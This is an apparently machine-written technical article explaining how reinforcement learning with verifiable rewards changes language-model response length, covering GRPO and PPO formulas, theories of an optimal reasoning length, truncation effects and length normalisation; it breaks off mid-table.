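# Simplicity bias and response length in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

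## What is trained, and what "shorter" and "simpler" mean

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training for many language models. By the time it starts, the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus. During fine-tuning, the model writes answers to problems in mathematics, programming or science, and a program checks each answer. A training algorithm then raises the probability of the answers that passed and lowers the probability of those that failed. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not require worked solutions. Most "reasoning" models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer, get much of their skill from it.

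The reward usually has no length term, but response length still changes during training, and different groups have reported changes in opposite directions. In the best-known example, from early 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a base model on checkable problems without first showing it any example solutions. The average response grew steadily through training, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI attributed the growth to the model learning on its own to use more text to check itself and try alternatives. However, both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, which complicates that explanation.

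In other runs, responses got shorter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on short Python problems. The median response shrank, and they asked why their length curves moved in the opposite direction from DeepSeek's. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model to answer questions using a search tool. In their longest run, the total fell from 6,435 tokens per attempt to 3,694, mostly because the model searched less often. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank to almost nothing under a standard algorithm. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), after training against a checker, the same models' answers to mathematics problems stayed near their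 old length, while their answers to open-ended chat prompts dropped from 668 tokens to about 440.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw responses shorten during training on LeetCode programming problems and, in *When More is Less*, called the tendency a "simplicity bias". The name suggests a preference built into the training method, but the token limit explains at least some cases. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models with the models they started from and found that training moves response length towards whatever earns the most reward under the token limit, so responses shrink to fit a short limit and grow under a long one. Distinguishing this effect from a real bias requires some technical tools.

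### How a response gets its length

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws the next one. The model in this role is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

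$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

$y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the response length. The response stops when the sampler draws a special end token. If this token had a constant probability of 1% at every position, responses would average 100 tokens, and at 0.5% they would average 200. In practice, the end token is improbable until the model has written an answer and very probable just after. Length therefore depends mostly on what the model writes before the end token becomes probable, for instance whether it starts a second check with "Wait". Training can change length by changing that text or by changing the end token's probability directly.

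The program also cuts off any response that reaches a maximum length without an end token. This is called truncation, and a truncated response normally scores zero because it never reaches a final answer.

### From a checked answer to an update

The verifiable reward $r(x,y)$ is simple. For mathematics, DeepSeek-AI gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, a program ran the solution against test cases. An equally weighted format reward required the model to put its reasoning between set markers. Plesner and colleagues used the fraction of unit tests passed as the reward, with a penalty of 0.25 for a response with no code block.

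Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. The obstacle is that nobody can differentiate through a checker. The way round it is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate. The result is the REINFORCE gradient, which Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, derive step by step:

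$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Under this formula, training samples a response, then adjusts the parameters slightly so that each token in the response becomes more probable, in proportion to the reward. Methods built on the formula are called policy-gradient methods.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the raw formula can reinforce responses but never suppress them, and its gradient estimates are noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for that prompt, reduces the noise. If the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, the expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one and the baseline's contribution therefore cancels out on average. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage,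 and it measures how much better the response did than expected. The update reinforces the response if the advantage is positive and suppresses it if the advantage is negative.

Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. A token's advantage is roughly how much the predicted reward rose after that token, blended with the changes after later tokens. PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates, so the policy drifts from the version that generated them. To correct for this, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The "proximal" in the name refers to a limit on this ratio. Once the ratio passes the limit in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops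 contributing to the update.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$ and $A_i$ its advantage, which every token in the response shares. The quantity to maximise, with both of its common regularising terms, is

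$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}+\alpha H_{i,t}\Big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that sampled it, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far the ratio can move from 1 before clipping applies. The factor $1/|y_i|$ normalises by response length, and this normalisation itself affects how long responses are.

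The term $D_{i,t}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which compares the policy with a reference model, a frozen copy usually taken from before reinforcement learning. It is given by $D_{i,t}=q-\log q-1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. DeepSeek-AI used $\beta=0.001$ and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

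The term $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy bonus, with weight $\alpha$. Entropy, $-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$ over all tokens $v$ that could come next, is zero when one token is certain and largest when all are equally likely, so the bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over more tokens. DeepSeek-AI's original GRPO has no such term ($\alpha=0$). According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Qwen 3's developers regulate entropy to keep it steady or rising, while Mistral's Magistral has neither a KL penalty nor an entropy term.

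### One GRPO step with numbers

Take a single mathematics problem and eight sampled responses, of which two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The two sides balance: twice 1.73 equals six times 0.58. (Software that divides by $G-1$ inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

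On the first update after sampling, every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1, so clipping has no effect. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses, including filler, mistakes the model later corrected, and the end token. It lowers the probability of every token in the other six. In practice, each step covers many problems; DeepSeek-AI used 32 questions with 16 responses each.

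Suppose the two correct responses ran to 400 and 1,600 tokens. Both get +1.73, because the reward doesn't depend on length. Suppose also that four of the six wrong responses were wrong because they hit the cap. The step then makes very long responses less likely, so the average length will probably fall, even though no term in the formula rewards brevity.

If all eight responses fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, so only the KL and entropy terms can change the policy.

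### Three meanings of "simpler"

Writers on this subject use "simpler" for at least three properties of a solution.

The plainest is fewer tokens. It is easy to count, and it is what most training curves show.

"Shorter" can also mean fewer reasoning steps, which are usually coarser. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model can compute 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 in six steps of one addition each or two steps of three additions each. The total work is the same, but each of the larger steps is harder to get right. On hard competition problems, they found that the step count with the highest accuracy fell from 14 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for a 72-billion-parameter one. They use "simplicity bias" for both this pattern and the falling response length in their reinforcement learning run. Fewer steps often means fewer tokens, but two coarse steps with a page of commentary take more tokens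 than six short lines of arithmetic.

The last meaning of "simpler" is more probable under the starting model. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "simplicity bias" in this sense. It treats reasoning as a path through a tree of statements. An easy path uses only transitions that are already likely under the pretrained model, such as simplifying a fraction, while a hard path contains at least one rare transition, such as noticing a symmetry. Every complete path in this setup has the same number of statements, so a preference for easy paths cannot be a preference for short ones. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a related pattern in practice, called "rank bias", in which GRPO seldom reinforces correct solutions that had low probability to begin with.

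These measures can diverge widely, as a coin puzzle shows. Suppose Ann tosses eleven fair coins and Bob tosses ten, and we want the probability that Ann gets more heads than Bob. The routine method sums binomial probabilities over every combination of outcomes, which takes many steps and many tokens. A symmetry argument takes fewer of both. Because Ann has one extra coin, she must get either more heads than Bob or more tails, but not both. Heads and tails are interchangeable, so the answer is one half. Now suppose the starting model tries the symmetry argument once in a hundred attempts and otherwise begins summing. The long calculation is then the simpler solution if simplicity means probability under the starting model, and training that favoured it would make responses longer. A group of eight samples would contain the symmetry argument only about 8% of the time.

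The probability of a particular string falls with every token added. At an average probability of 0.9 per token, a 100-token response has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, and a 1,000-token response about 1 in $10^{46}$. *Rewarding the Unlikely* ranks responses by the probability of the full string under the current policy, which tends to put long responses among the unlikely ones whatever their method. It is cleaner to compare the total probability of each approach, summed over all the ways of wording it.

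"Simplicity bias" also has an older, separate meaning in machine learning, which is that networks learn simple rules first and intricate ones later or never. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) reports that language models can behave like tables of common word sequences early in training, and that many only later learn rules based on sentence structure. Asked to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model with the simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model with the structural rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Both outputs have seven words. Simplicity here is a property of the rule that maps inputs to outputs, so evidence of this bias doesn't indicate how long a chain of thought will be after reinforcement learning.

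### When a change in length counts as a bias

If long responses fail more often or run into the length cap, maximising the reward requires shortening them. The word "bias" should be kept for changes in length that training produces even when they don't increase the reward, which can be tested directly.

Most reports of shortening do not meet that standard. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that their 8,192-token cap acted as a hidden length penalty. In every run, the share of responses that hit the cap rose and fell with the share that had no valid answer, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. They add that the starting model may already have leaned towards brief tool use, but they did not test this. Plesner and colleagues noticed early responses that looped through "But wait" and "Alternatively" until the token budget ran out, but they did not measure how often this happened. The drop in length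 they report could therefore equally reflect a bias or a model learning to finish its responses.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a tighter, theoretical case in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. They analyse a very small transformer that must find the end of a chain of linked points, with a reward that depends only on the last point it names. They prove that a model that walks straight along the chain and one that wanders back and forth for arbitrarily long can both score arbitrarily close to perfect. Training nonetheless converges on the straight walk, provided enough of the training examples start near the end of the chain. They call this an implicit bias towards efficiency. The result may not fully pass the test, though, because the reward could still be favouring short walks. Partway through training, the model still has an appreciable probability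 of jumping to the wrong chain, and a longer walk gives it more chances to do so.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems chosen because the model never solved them. Every response earned the same reward, −0.5, whatever its length. Responses still grew longer, which they attribute to how PPO computes its loss. When they used GRPO on unsolvable problems, the reward and policy loss stayed at zero, but the shortest responses in each batch became much shorter. Because all advantages were also zero, they attribute this shortening to the KL penalty.

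## How rewarding correct answers selects a length

When every response to a problem earns the same reward, accuracy cannot influence length, so the changes that Fatemi and colleagues saw on unsolvable problems must come from another part of the training method. On many training problems, though, some responses succeed and others fail. If the successful ones tend to be shorter or longer than the failures, reinforcing them shifts the length of the model's responses in the same direction. Wu and colleagues built a theory of which length this process favors, measured in reasoning steps rather than tokens.

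### Why more steps help and then hurt

The theory uses a long sum as its example problem. The model works through the sum's $T$ additions in $N$ steps of equal size. A step goes wrong if the model writes down the wrong piece of the sum to work on next, or writes down the right piece but adds it up incorrectly.

Wu and colleagues give the first mistake a probability of $T/C$, where $C$ is the size of the largest problem that training prepared the model for. This probability is the same for large and small steps. They based that assumption on small models they had trained: between steps of one addition and steps of twelve, the loss on the written-down piece differed about threefold, while the loss on its answer differed by a factor of 10,000. The second mistake has probability $T/(NM)$, where $M$ is the model's capability, roughly the largest number of additions it can do in one step. Smaller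 steps therefore make this mistake rarer. The final answer is right only if every step is right, so the accuracy is

$$A(N)=\alpha\left[\left(1-\frac TC\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

The constant $\alpha$ covers copying that the model has to do however it divides the sum, and it doesn't affect which $N$ is best. As $N$ grows, the second factor approaches 1, but the first stays constant, and raising it to a higher power makes the product smaller. Accuracy therefore rises at first and then falls.

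To find the peak, take the logarithm of $A(N)$, differentiate and set the result to zero:

$$\ln\left(1-\frac TC\right)+\ln\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)+\frac{T/(NM)}{1-T/(NM)}=0$$

Now write $u=1/(1-T/(NM))$, which is always greater than 1. The last two terms become $-\ln u+u-1$, and the equation rearranges to $ue^{-u}=(1-T/C)/e$. Solving for $u$ requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of $we^w$. It has two real values in this range, and only the lower one, $W_{-1}$, makes $u$ greater than 1. With $Z=-u$, the best number of steps is

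$$N^*=\frac{TZ}{M(Z+1)},\qquad Z=W_{-1}\left(-\frac{1-T/C}{e}\right)$$

Suppose that $T/C=0.01$ and $T/M=0.6$. Then $Z\approx-1.149$ and $N^*\approx4.6$. A real chain has a whole number of steps, and the accuracies, leaving out $\alpha$, are:

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.6% | 48.0% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 44.5% | 33.1% |

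Accuracy stays within 1.5 percentage points of its peak anywhere from three to ten steps. In this range, the reward therefore has only a weak effect on length, and another part of the training method could change length substantially with little loss of accuracy.

$Z$ depends only on $T/C$, so doubling the model's capability $M$ exactly halves the best number of steps, to 2.3. Doubling the problem's size instead raises the best number to 6.8, which is less than double because each step also grows by about a third. When $T/C$ is small, the best number is roughly $\sqrt{TC/2}/M$, which rises with the square root of the problem's size.

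In this formula, any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Real chains of thought often contain checks that catch earlier mistakes, and a model that checks well could keep benefiting from extra steps in much longer chains. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as one more way of dividing up a task and do not model them separately. They also extend the theory to a wider family of error rates, but there they prove a weaker result, which is that accuracy falls to zero for extremely long chains and that the best length has a lower bound. This bound falls as capability rises, but that doesn't prove that the best length also falls.

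### How training finds the best length

To connect the best length with reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues reduce training to a single choice. The model picks a length from a fixed list $N_1,\dots,N_k$, with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, and earns a reward of 1 with probability $A(N_i)$. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The expected reward is $J=\sum_i\pi_iA(N_i)$. Each probability comes from an adjustable score $\theta_i$, and the gradient for that score is

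$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\big(A(N_i)-J\big)$$

Length affects this expression only through accuracy. Suppose a model picks a four-step solution 10% of the time and a ten-step solution 90% of the time, with accuracies of 80% and 60% respectively. The expected reward is 0.62. The gradient is $0.1\times0.18=+0.018$ for the short solution and $0.9\times(-0.02)=-0.018$ for the long one, so training favours the short one. If the accuracies were swapped, training would favour the long one.

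Wu and colleagues prove that, with small enough updates, the policy ends up always choosing the most accurate length. In their proof, the probability of each length $N_i$ changes at the rate $\pi_i(A(N_i)-J)$. Plain gradient ascent on the scores changes the probabilities of rarely chosen lengths more slowly, but the policy still eventually settles on the most accurate length. The reward doesn't favor either of two equally accurate lengths, so it isn't the cause if training moves a model from one to the other.

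The proof also holds the accuracies fixed, but real training improves them. If training raises $M$, the best length drops while the model is still moving towards it. *SmartThinker* (2026), which trains reasoning models with a reward that includes a changing length target, describes a moving optimum of this kind. During its training run, the estimated best length was generally shorter than the model's responses.

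Wu and colleagues tested the bandit prediction on a small model with the GPT-2 architecture. They first trained it on worked solutions to sums that used different step sizes in equal proportion. They then trained it with PPO on sums of 24 additions, rewarding only correct final answers. Five-step solutions were right 96% of the time, compared with 95% for 6 steps, 94% for 8, 89% for 12 and 68% for 24. After 40 training steps, the model favoured five-step solutions.

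This is the predicted result, but five steps was also the shortest option shown, so we can't tell from this run whether training favored accuracy or brevity. A better test would start the model on two- or three-step solutions that were less accurate than five-step ones and see whether training made it write longer solutions.

The accuracies also fit the formula poorly. If a five-step chain succeeds 96% of the time, the model must avoid copying the wrong piece at least $0.96^{1/5}\approx99.2\%$ of the time at each step. Under the formula, this chance stays constant and the additions get easier as steps shrink, so a 24-step chain should succeed at least 82% of the time, well above the measured 68%. Some of this gap may be sampling error, since Wu and colleagues' standard test used 100 questions per setting. Mistakes may also become more frequent as the written solution gets longer. In that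 case there would still be a best length, but the formula would predict the wrong one.

### Larger models, and other reasons for a best length

The evidence from practical language models comes from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each model wrote 60 solutions to each of 30 difficult questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Wu and colleagues varied the length by showing the models worked examples at three levels of detail, without asking for a particular number of steps. They counted each non-empty line as a step. This experiment produced the drop from 14 steps to 4 between the smallest and largest models.

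The direction of that result is more reliable than the numbers. Wu and colleagues divided the line counts by five to group them before comparing models, so "14 steps" may stand for many more than 14 lines. They also note that each length group contained different questions. If the longer groups contained more of the hard questions, that alone would make long solutions look less accurate. Their question-by-question comparison of best lengths avoids this problem. Across 100 questions, the best length for the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose with difficulty (a correlation of 0.57). For four other models, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.47.

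Besides accumulating mistakes, a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting could also explain why there is a best length. Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, compare writing a chain of thought with running a noisy optimiser, where each step moves the model's "reasoning state" closer to a solution. In their theory, noise is inversely proportional to length, so a short chain is noisy and stops far from the solution (underfitting), while a long chain has little noise and fits the details of the particular prompt too closely (overfitting). They derive an upper bound on the error with one term that shrinks like $1/L$ as the length $L$ grows and another that grows like $\sqrt{L\log L}$, so the bound is lowest at an intermediate length.

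An upper bound can have a minimum where the actual error does not, and Gan and colleagues describe their central definitions as theoretical tools, not computable functions. Their experiments agree with Wu and colleagues on the main trends. During training, Qwen2.5-7B's chains settled at longer lengths for harder mathematics, and larger models in three families settled at shorter lengths. However, Gan and colleagues treat the length at which training settles as the best length, which assumes what needs testing, that training converges to the best length. They also conclude that the final length does not depend on the training algorithm, because five algorithms arrived at similar lengths. This can't hold in general, since PPO and GRPO pushed length in opposite directions on Fatemi and colleagues' unsolvable problems.

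The two theories differ in at least one prediction. Gan and colleagues' overfitting term shrinks as the number of training examples increases, so with enough examples the best length should keep rising. Wu and colleagues' formula has no such term and predicts that very long chains fail even on familiar problems.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer another explanation. They treat answering a question as choosing one of $K$ possible answers, and argue that the error of a single choice among $m$ options grows like $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. Reasoning replaces one large choice with $n$ smaller ones, where $K=m^n$. The errors of the smaller choices add up to about $n\,m^{2/d}$, which is smallest when $m=e^{d/2}$ and $n=2\ln K/d$. With a million possible answers and $d=3$,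 the best number of steps is about nine, with four or five options each. If there are few possible answers, reasoning in steps increases the error.

In this theory, more training data lowers the error of every choice by the same factor, so it improves accuracy without changing the best number of steps. Something else, such as a larger $d$, would have to explain why larger models do best with fewer steps. Nadgir and colleagues also dispute that reasoning length measures difficulty, because the greatest possible gain from reasoning depends only on $K$ and $d$. But the best depth in their theory increases with the number of possible answers, so they disagree with Wu and colleagues less on this point than it seems.

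### Whether responses shrink depends on where they start

Wu and colleagues use "simplicity bias" to mean both that more capable models have a shorter best length and that reinforcement learning shortens responses. Their theory supports the first claim, but it supports the second only for a model that starts above its best length. In the worked example, a model that usually takes ten steps gains accuracy by moving to five, and so does a model that usually takes two. Neither change is a bias in the sense of changing length without increasing the reward. The theory predicts the shortening in their LeetCode run if the model's responses were too long at the start, but the shortening does not show that they were. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Wu and colleagues no longer use the phrase and say instead that reinforcement learning calibrates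 length.

A clear example of both directions comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*. They trained three models with ordinary GRPO on the same 7,500 MATH problems, as a baseline for a method of their own. These are the averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 391 | 3,115 | 6.9% | 11.1% |
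| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5,237 | 3,772 | 15.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,736 | 3,620 | 21.3% | 51.2% |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting models. Google had tuned Gemma to give short, direct answers, and its longer attempts succeeded more often. The Qwen models initially produced repetitive text, which training removed. A fixed preference for short responses can't explain both results.

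The Gemma run is still weak evidence that training finds the best length. Responses became eight times longer while accuracy rose by about four percentage points. The same model reached 11.7% with only 2,399 tokens when trained with Wang, Zhu and colleagues' own method, which also rewards individual stretches of reasoning. Plain GRPO therefore seems to have made responses longer than was useful, which suggests that something besides accuracy was lengthening them. The Qwen results have a different problem, because both models' responses started well above the training limit of 3,072 tokens. The paper gives the same limit for testing but reports averages above it, so the direction of the length changes is more reliable than the exact token counts.

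Changing the training data can also reverse the trend in response length for a single model. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports two training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with the same GRPO-like algorithm. Response length collapsed when the training data consisted only of ViRL39k, a set of visual reasoning problems, but grew when the data also included the mathematics problems of DAPO-MATH-17K. The paper suggests that datasets differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers.

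Changing the reward can have a similar effect. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) based the reward on the probability the model assigned to the reference answer after writing its chain of thought. When the reward was the logarithm of that probability, longer chains received lower rewards at the start of training, and chains became shorter. Their length later recovered on problems with checkable answers, but on other problems it fell to ten tokens and stayed there. When the reward was the probability itself, length and reward were not linked at the start, and chains did not show the initial shortening on checkable problems.

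The collapse to near-zero length in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* also depended on the reward. Under plain GRPO, the model learned to give terse answers with no visible reasoning, which was enough to earn the outcome reward. When training used the project's own reward, which also scored the reasoning against written criteria, and had no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable.

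A noisy checker, by contrast, need not change whether responses get longer or shorter. If its mistakes are random and unrelated to length, the most accurate length still earns the highest average reward, as long as the checker is right more often than wrong. Plesner and colleagues found that their code models' responses shortened along similar paths with clean rewards and with noise at a rate of 0.1, although they caution that this doesn't rule out an effect of noise on length.

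### Correct responses are usually shorter

For models that already write long chains of thought, accuracy and brevity often go together. Fatemi and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The 3,314 correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and the 686 incorrect ones averaged 11,519. The overall mean was therefore

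$$\frac{3{,}314\times3{,}518+686\times11{,}519}{4{,}000}\approx4{,}890$$

If training removed the incorrect responses and left the correct ones unchanged, the mean length would fall 28%, to 3,518 tokens, without any individual chain of thought becoming more concise. The same calculation gives a drop of 14% for the 7-billion-parameter version of the model and 18% for Microsoft's Phi-4. Mean length can therefore fall during training because fewer responses are incorrect, rather than because the reasoning is more concise. Plotting the length of correct responses separately would show whether they had become shorter.

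Fatemi and colleagues attribute the gap to "deadends", points in a response after which a correct answer becomes unlikely. Longer responses have more chances to reach one, and a model that has reached one may repeat itself indefinitely. This resembles Wu and colleagues' accumulating mistakes, except that a response may also be long because it has already gone wrong.

The 28% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. It compares responses to different problems, and hard problems produce both more wrong answers and longer responses. For example, if a model always solves an easy problem in 1,000 tokens and always fails a hard one in 10,000, its correct responses are 9,000 tokens shorter on average. But GRPO would reinforce none of these responses, because it compares each response only with others to the same problem. If the model later learned to solve the hard problem, its correct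 responses to it would probably be long too.

What matters for training is the gap within each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and each response's probability changes at the rate in Wu and colleagues' proof, the mean length for that problem changes at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,(L_{\text{correct}}-L_{\text{wrong}})$$

where the two $L$s are the mean lengths of correct and wrong responses to it. The pressure vanishes when the model always succeeds or always fails, and for a given gap it is greatest when the model succeeds half the time. In a real network, responses share parameters, so this is only an approximation, but it shows which measurement to look for.

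Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, measured this more directly. They sampled 20 responses per question from four reasoning models and compared the shortest, a random one and the longest for the same question. They excluded responses that ran out of room before finishing their reasoning, so the token limit can't explain the gap. The average accuracies on three mathematics competitions were:

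| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The pattern was weaker on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On the hardest third of the questions for each model, correct responses were slightly longer than wrong ones for three models and equal in length for the fourth. Training on such questions would not push a model toward shorter responses, and might push it slightly toward longer ones.

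Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, also found a peak in accuracy when they compared samples for the same question. They took ten samples per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models and ranked them by length. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy was highest for the second-shortest sample on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For DeepScaleR, the same model after further reinforcement learning, it was highest for the shortest on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K. The peak was always in the shorter half, though the shortest samples were sometimes too short.

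These comparisons raise a problem for the idea that training converges on the most accurate length. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, yet their shortest responses were still more accurate on average than random ones. Their training may have stopped too early, or something else may have kept their responses longer than the most accurate length. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of short responses, because the shortest of 20 attempts is often the one in which the model happened to find a good approach early. Hassid and colleagues give some support to this second explanation. They counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking and found fewer of them in correct responses, in almost all cases even among responses of similar length. Stopping a struggling attempt sooner would not make it a good one, but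 reinforcing the good ones would still reduce the average length.

### The token limit as a hidden length penalty

Truncation also links length to reward, because a response cut off at the length limit gets no reward even if the model was a few lines from the right answer. The expected reward for a solution method is therefore the chance that it finishes within the limit multiplied by its accuracy when it does.

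Suppose a careful method is right 90% of the time when it finishes but runs over the length limit in 30% of attempts. Its average reward is 0.63. A quicker method that always finishes and is right 75% of the time averages 0.75, so training will favour it. If the limit is high enough for every attempt to finish, the careful method averages 0.90 and training will favour it instead. The model and the problems are the same in both cases, and the reward has no length term in either.

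This effect makes it hard to interpret runs in which length appears to fall by itself. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with a deliberately simple version of GRPO that had no length penalty, KL penalty or entropy bonus. The average response fell from around 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000 and stayed there, while the average reward continued to rise over the 4,000-step run. *JustRL* describes the shortening as natural compression. But the run also limited responses to about 15,000 tokens, and a model that averages 8,000 probably exceeds that limit fairly often, so truncation could also explain the shortening. The later plateau is consistent with this, because truncation puts less pressure on length once nearly every response finishes within the limit.

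The plateau fits Wu and colleagues' theory equally well, since a model's response length should stop changing once it reaches the best length. The plateau could also come from the removal of long, wrong responses that would have failed under any limit. Measuring the share of truncated responses at each step would help distinguish these explanations, as would a second run with a much higher limit. If truncation was responsible, responses in the second run should shorten less, or even lengthen. Yang's comparison of released models suggests that the limit is often a large part of the explanation.

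Truncation can also distort measurements of the length gap between correct and wrong responses. Su and colleagues limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,106 tokens for one model and 6,521 for the other, compared with fewer than 3,000 for correct answers. Averages so close to the limit suggest that many of the wrong responses were cut off. Some of them might have been correct with more tokens, in which case the limit caused those failures and made long reasoning look less accurate than it was.

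## How the loss formula favours short or long responses

The reward and the token limit affect response length by determining which responses score well. The loss formula can also affect length, even when responses have the same score, because it determines how much each response counts in the update.

### Dividing by response length

GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length in tokens, $|y_i|$, so that long and short responses count equally. Suppose two correct responses to the same problem have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and each has an advantage of +1. Each token then has a weight of 1/100 in the short response and 1/1,000 in the long one.

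Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the REINFORCE gradient contains no such division. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, arrive at the same undivided sum as an approximation that holds while the policy stays close to the version that sampled the responses. Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, dividing that sum by the length has the same effect as dividing the advantage:

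$$\frac{A}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{A}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

GRPO therefore treats the short correct response as if its advantage were 0.01 and the long one as if its advantage were 0.001. If both responses were wrong, with an advantage of −1, these values would be −0.01 and −0.001, so the long response would get a tenth of the short one's penalty. Liu and colleagues call this a length bias. It favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

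It is less obvious what this does to the average length. Suppose a model has four equally likely responses to a problem. Two are correct and have 1,000 tokens each, one is wrong and has 200 tokens, and one is wrong and has 4,000. Half are correct, so the advantages are +1 and −1. As in Wu and colleagues' proof, let each response's probability change in proportion to the gap between its own (effective) advantage and the average one:

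| Response | Advantage | Probability without the division | Advantage divided by length | Probability with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
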